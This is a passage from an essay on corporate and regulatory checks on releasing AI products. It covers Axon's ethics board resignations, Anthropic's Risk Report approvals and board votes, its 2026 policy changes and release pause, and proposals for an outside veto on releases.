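Axon had often followed the board's advice when the two disagreed in private. It left facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool that collected data from social media. The members also valued seeing what Axon was thinking of building, because they could then warn legislators and the public.

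The resignations seem to have stopped the Taser drone project after the board's vote had failed to do so. Days earlier, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead because the drone might save lives, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He halted the project after most of the board had resigned.

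A threat to resign can also deter a company beforehand, but only if the company believes it. Suppose a product would earn the company 10 units and a public resignation would cost it 30. The company should follow the board's advice only if it thinks the chance of resignation is above one in three. Axon either doubted that its board would leave or underestimated the damage. Advisers can make that mistake less likely by agreeing in advance what would make them resign and telling the company.

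Members can resign only once, and the company keeps whichever advisers objected least. It can also return to the idea later, when nobody inside can warn the public. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company later bought a maker of military drones. The resignations had not ended Axon's interest in drones, though the purchase does not mean that it revived the school project.

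Resignation is also a poor safeguard against a release that nobody can undo. Axon had not yet built the product it announced, so the nine people who resigned had time to change the company's mind. If the company had already published the weights of a dangerous AI model (the files needed to run it), resigning four days later would have been too late.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the company's risk policy, make the decision. Under version 3.4 of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, the safeguards and the reasons for continuing. Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The two officials then decide whether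 the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release.

Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. In the earlier example of OpenAI's chief executive and the chair of its advisory group, requiring a second approval cut false approvals from 20% to 4%. Anthropic gets that protection only if the officer is willing to refuse, and the officer works for the company the chief executive runs.

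The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors, normally learn of the decision after the two decision-makers have made it. They receive the Risk Report and the staff's criticism of it. Both must explicitly approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument, which holds that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

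There is good reason to be stricter about this argument. Suppose that a dangerous release would do 1,000 units of harm and a needless delay one unit. If a rival is 90% likely to release something equally dangerous anyway, and a second release adds no harm, then Anthropic's release adds only 100 units on average. The loss ratio falls from 1,000 to 100, as it did in the example of OpenAI's stockholders, so a lower quota becomes best. But the rival can reason the same way about Anthropic. Each company then approves more readily because it expects the other to, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. Directors and trustees who did not build the model may be quicker to notice this.

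Anthropic's stricter rule applies when the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role", but the policy leaves judgment calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An officer who considers the argument minor can therefore approve the report with only the chief executive's agreement. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, since the chair of its advisory group can decide that a model falls outside the procedure. Anthropic could close its gap by letting any director or trustee declare that the stricter rule applies.

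The consent also applies to each Risk Report rather than each model, and Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not specify whether the board and the Trust must approve the analysis.

| | Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Anthropic, usual case | Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role |
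|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Axon, after the board's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Trust |
| How many must agree | One company; the advice itself passed 8 to 4 | Apparently both; no rule for a disagreement | All four; the policy sets no quota inside the board or the Trust |
| Default | Axon could go ahead | No approval, but the board's silence does not delay one | No approval |
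| Who can overrule | Nobody on the board | The board, through its general authority over the company | No further body named in the policy |

### Counting votes on Anthropic's board

The board's approval protects less if the person seeking it also votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's board had seven seats before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the Trust had the right to fill four of them. One of those four was empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive broke ties.

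Suppose that the chief executive has wrongly approved a dangerous report and votes for it again on the board, and that every other director is right 80% of the time. With six directors, two more yes votes are enough, because the chief executive can break the resulting tie. That happens 26% of the time. If the seventh seat were full, approval would take three of the other six directors, which would happen 9.9% of the time. If the chief executive stood aside, as members of American research review boards do when they have a conflict of interest, three of the remaining five would have to be wrong, which would happen 5.8% of the time.

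The share sale may have changed the tie-break, but vacancies still matter because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, gives the Trust's directors a majority of the *authorised* seats. Empty seats count towards that majority but cast no votes.

According to the prospectus, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove those directors. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a release that did not need their consent, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, and the model might be public by then.

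The founders have a separate source of power, a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

That combination deserves attention because of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid". *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. At Anthropic, if thezvi is right, founders and employees could get their way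 by voting, without a revolt.

Employees do not always favor taking risks. Anthropic must give at least 200 employees each Risk Report without deletions, and it promises not to impose agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. If each of 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of speaking out about a misleading report, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If each had a 0.1% chance, that would fall to 18%. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received the full report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive, which is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if something is missing.

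The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by The Standard. The report mentions no power to stop a release. If the committee had this power, the number of votes needed to use it would matter, as it does for OpenAI's committee. Two members who are each right 80% of the time would let through 36% of dangerous models if both had to agree to a halt, but 4% if either could order one.

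### What the 2026 rewrite gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter default. It had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still left some room for judgment. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels".

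Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do but that it cannot promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may be less safe, because the careless ones then set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

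Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well. Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing in secret, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often won't know. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, neither promise applies. The Challenger launch went ahead under a similar arrangement, because the people who wanted to stop it had to produce proof they could not get.

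The policy has since gained some checks. In April 2026, Anthropic let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their disagreements with it. But they get the report up to a week after the directors do and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete such reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. That change would matter more than adding another voter with the same evidence, because a reviewer who has examined the tests separately can catch an error that everyone inside the company shares.

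Risks are becoming harder to judge as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the people who sign the reports are now right less often, two signatures are much weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

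### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

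Neither of the policy's two promises to delay is known to have applied, so Anthropic appears to have made this choice voluntarily. That counts in favour of its leadership, and against thezvi's earlier conclusion from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

A voluntary pause is little evidence of what would happen if the chief executive wanted to release a model and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after the company missed a revenue target. A company with public shareholders will eventually face that situation.

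### An approval that a company can skip

Written approval rules also fail when a product can reach the public without the approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of the models they shared. In 2024, the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had run a test in India of a version of Bing that used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, without first getting the board's approval.

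A higher quota on that board would have changed nothing, because nobody had asked it to vote. A missile officer cannot launch without a second person's key, and software can enforce a similar rule. In 2024, Anthropic described security measures that included requiring several people to authorise access to a model's weights. A company could require the same for releases, so that its servers would not offer a new model to customers until each required approver had entered a separate authorisation. A member's absence would then delay the release instead of making it easier.

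### What outside rules require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board, but gives the committee no stated power to stop a release. OpenAI's safety committee already has more authority than the accord calls for.

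American state laws on AI mostly require developers to disclose information. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and New York will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither state requires a developer to get an official's consent before releasing a model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, leaves each developer to define the level of risk it will accept. But under the act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This power is the closest that any of these rules comes to an outsider's veto. It works better against a model that runs on the company's own servers than against one whose weights people have already downloaded.

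In September, Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to that of employees. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. He does not mention giving them a vote on releases. Their position resembles that of Axon's ethics board, but with much better access to the evidence. Their influence will depend on whether they can publish an objection in time.

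### Proposals for a binding vote

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier (2023), sets out the choices involved in designing such a board: what it is responsible for, its legal form, its members, its resources, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company. Axon had decided before anyone joined that its board would only advise, and the members accepted this. They resigned because the company did not keep its promise to consult them. A company that wants only advice can still bind itself to wait for it, for example by agreeing not to announce a product until the board has reported.

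Amodei's November essay proposes a law with a much stronger check. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the most advanced models, and regulators could block a model's commercial release, or even its training and use inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. As Mathur describes it, the proposal sets no voting quota for the regulator's decision. It also appears to require the regulator to show that the risk is unacceptable, whereas a licensing rule would require the developer to show that the model is safe.

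Whether the regulator could use the power in practice would depend on how certain the law required it to be. Anthropic had earlier shared a draft federal bill with Congress that critics thought set far too high a bar. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's systems and objected that the bill would override much of state law. Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, including the delay of its Mythos model. Those decisions are relevant to how far people should trust Anthropic, but a law would also govern companies that had made no such decisions.

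People who oppose an outside veto usually worry about secrecy, speed or competition. Giving a trusted evaluator the power to object adds little to the risk of a leak, because that risk comes from access to the model. An outsider who can block a model must know a good deal about it, and could leak its secrets or have them stolen. Companies that admit embedded evaluators have already accepted this risk, and Anthropic already binds its outside reviewers to confidentiality.

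A better objection is that a veto can be too slow. A developer that discovers a flaw in a released model may need to change it within hours, and a veto over every change would keep the dangerous version in use. The rule could instead cover only new models and changes that make a model more capable or remove a safeguard, leaving the company free to restrict or withdraw a model at any time. Some repairs would be hard to classify because a patch can have side effects, so the company would need a fast review for those.

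Competition is the hardest objection to answer. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei argues that a leading company can set an example that others copy, partly because recruits tell the firms they turned down why they chose a safer one. On that view, a veto that binds only the most careful developer would reduce its influence on other developers as well as its sales.

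Now that Anthropic has chosen to wait, it is easier to judge how much a delay sets a company back. Amodei argues that Anthropic's delay of about six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are six to 12 months behind. An outside review of the kind in Anthropic's policy takes 30 days. If reviewers finished it before each major release instead of after, the delay would be shorter than the one Anthropic accepted voluntarily, though it would recur with every model. Part of the review could also run alongside the company's own tests.

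A national rule that applied to every American developer would remove most of the advantage one could gain over another by skipping the review. It would not bind foreign rivals, so it would use up some of the American lead. With a six-month lead, American developers could accept a 30-day review but probably not an open-ended one, so an outside body with a veto would need a deadline. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer may sell the model if the deadline passes without a decision. If it may, the developer gains by answering questions slowly, but if it may not, the regulator can block a release by doing nothing, which is the power OpenAI denied its own advisers.
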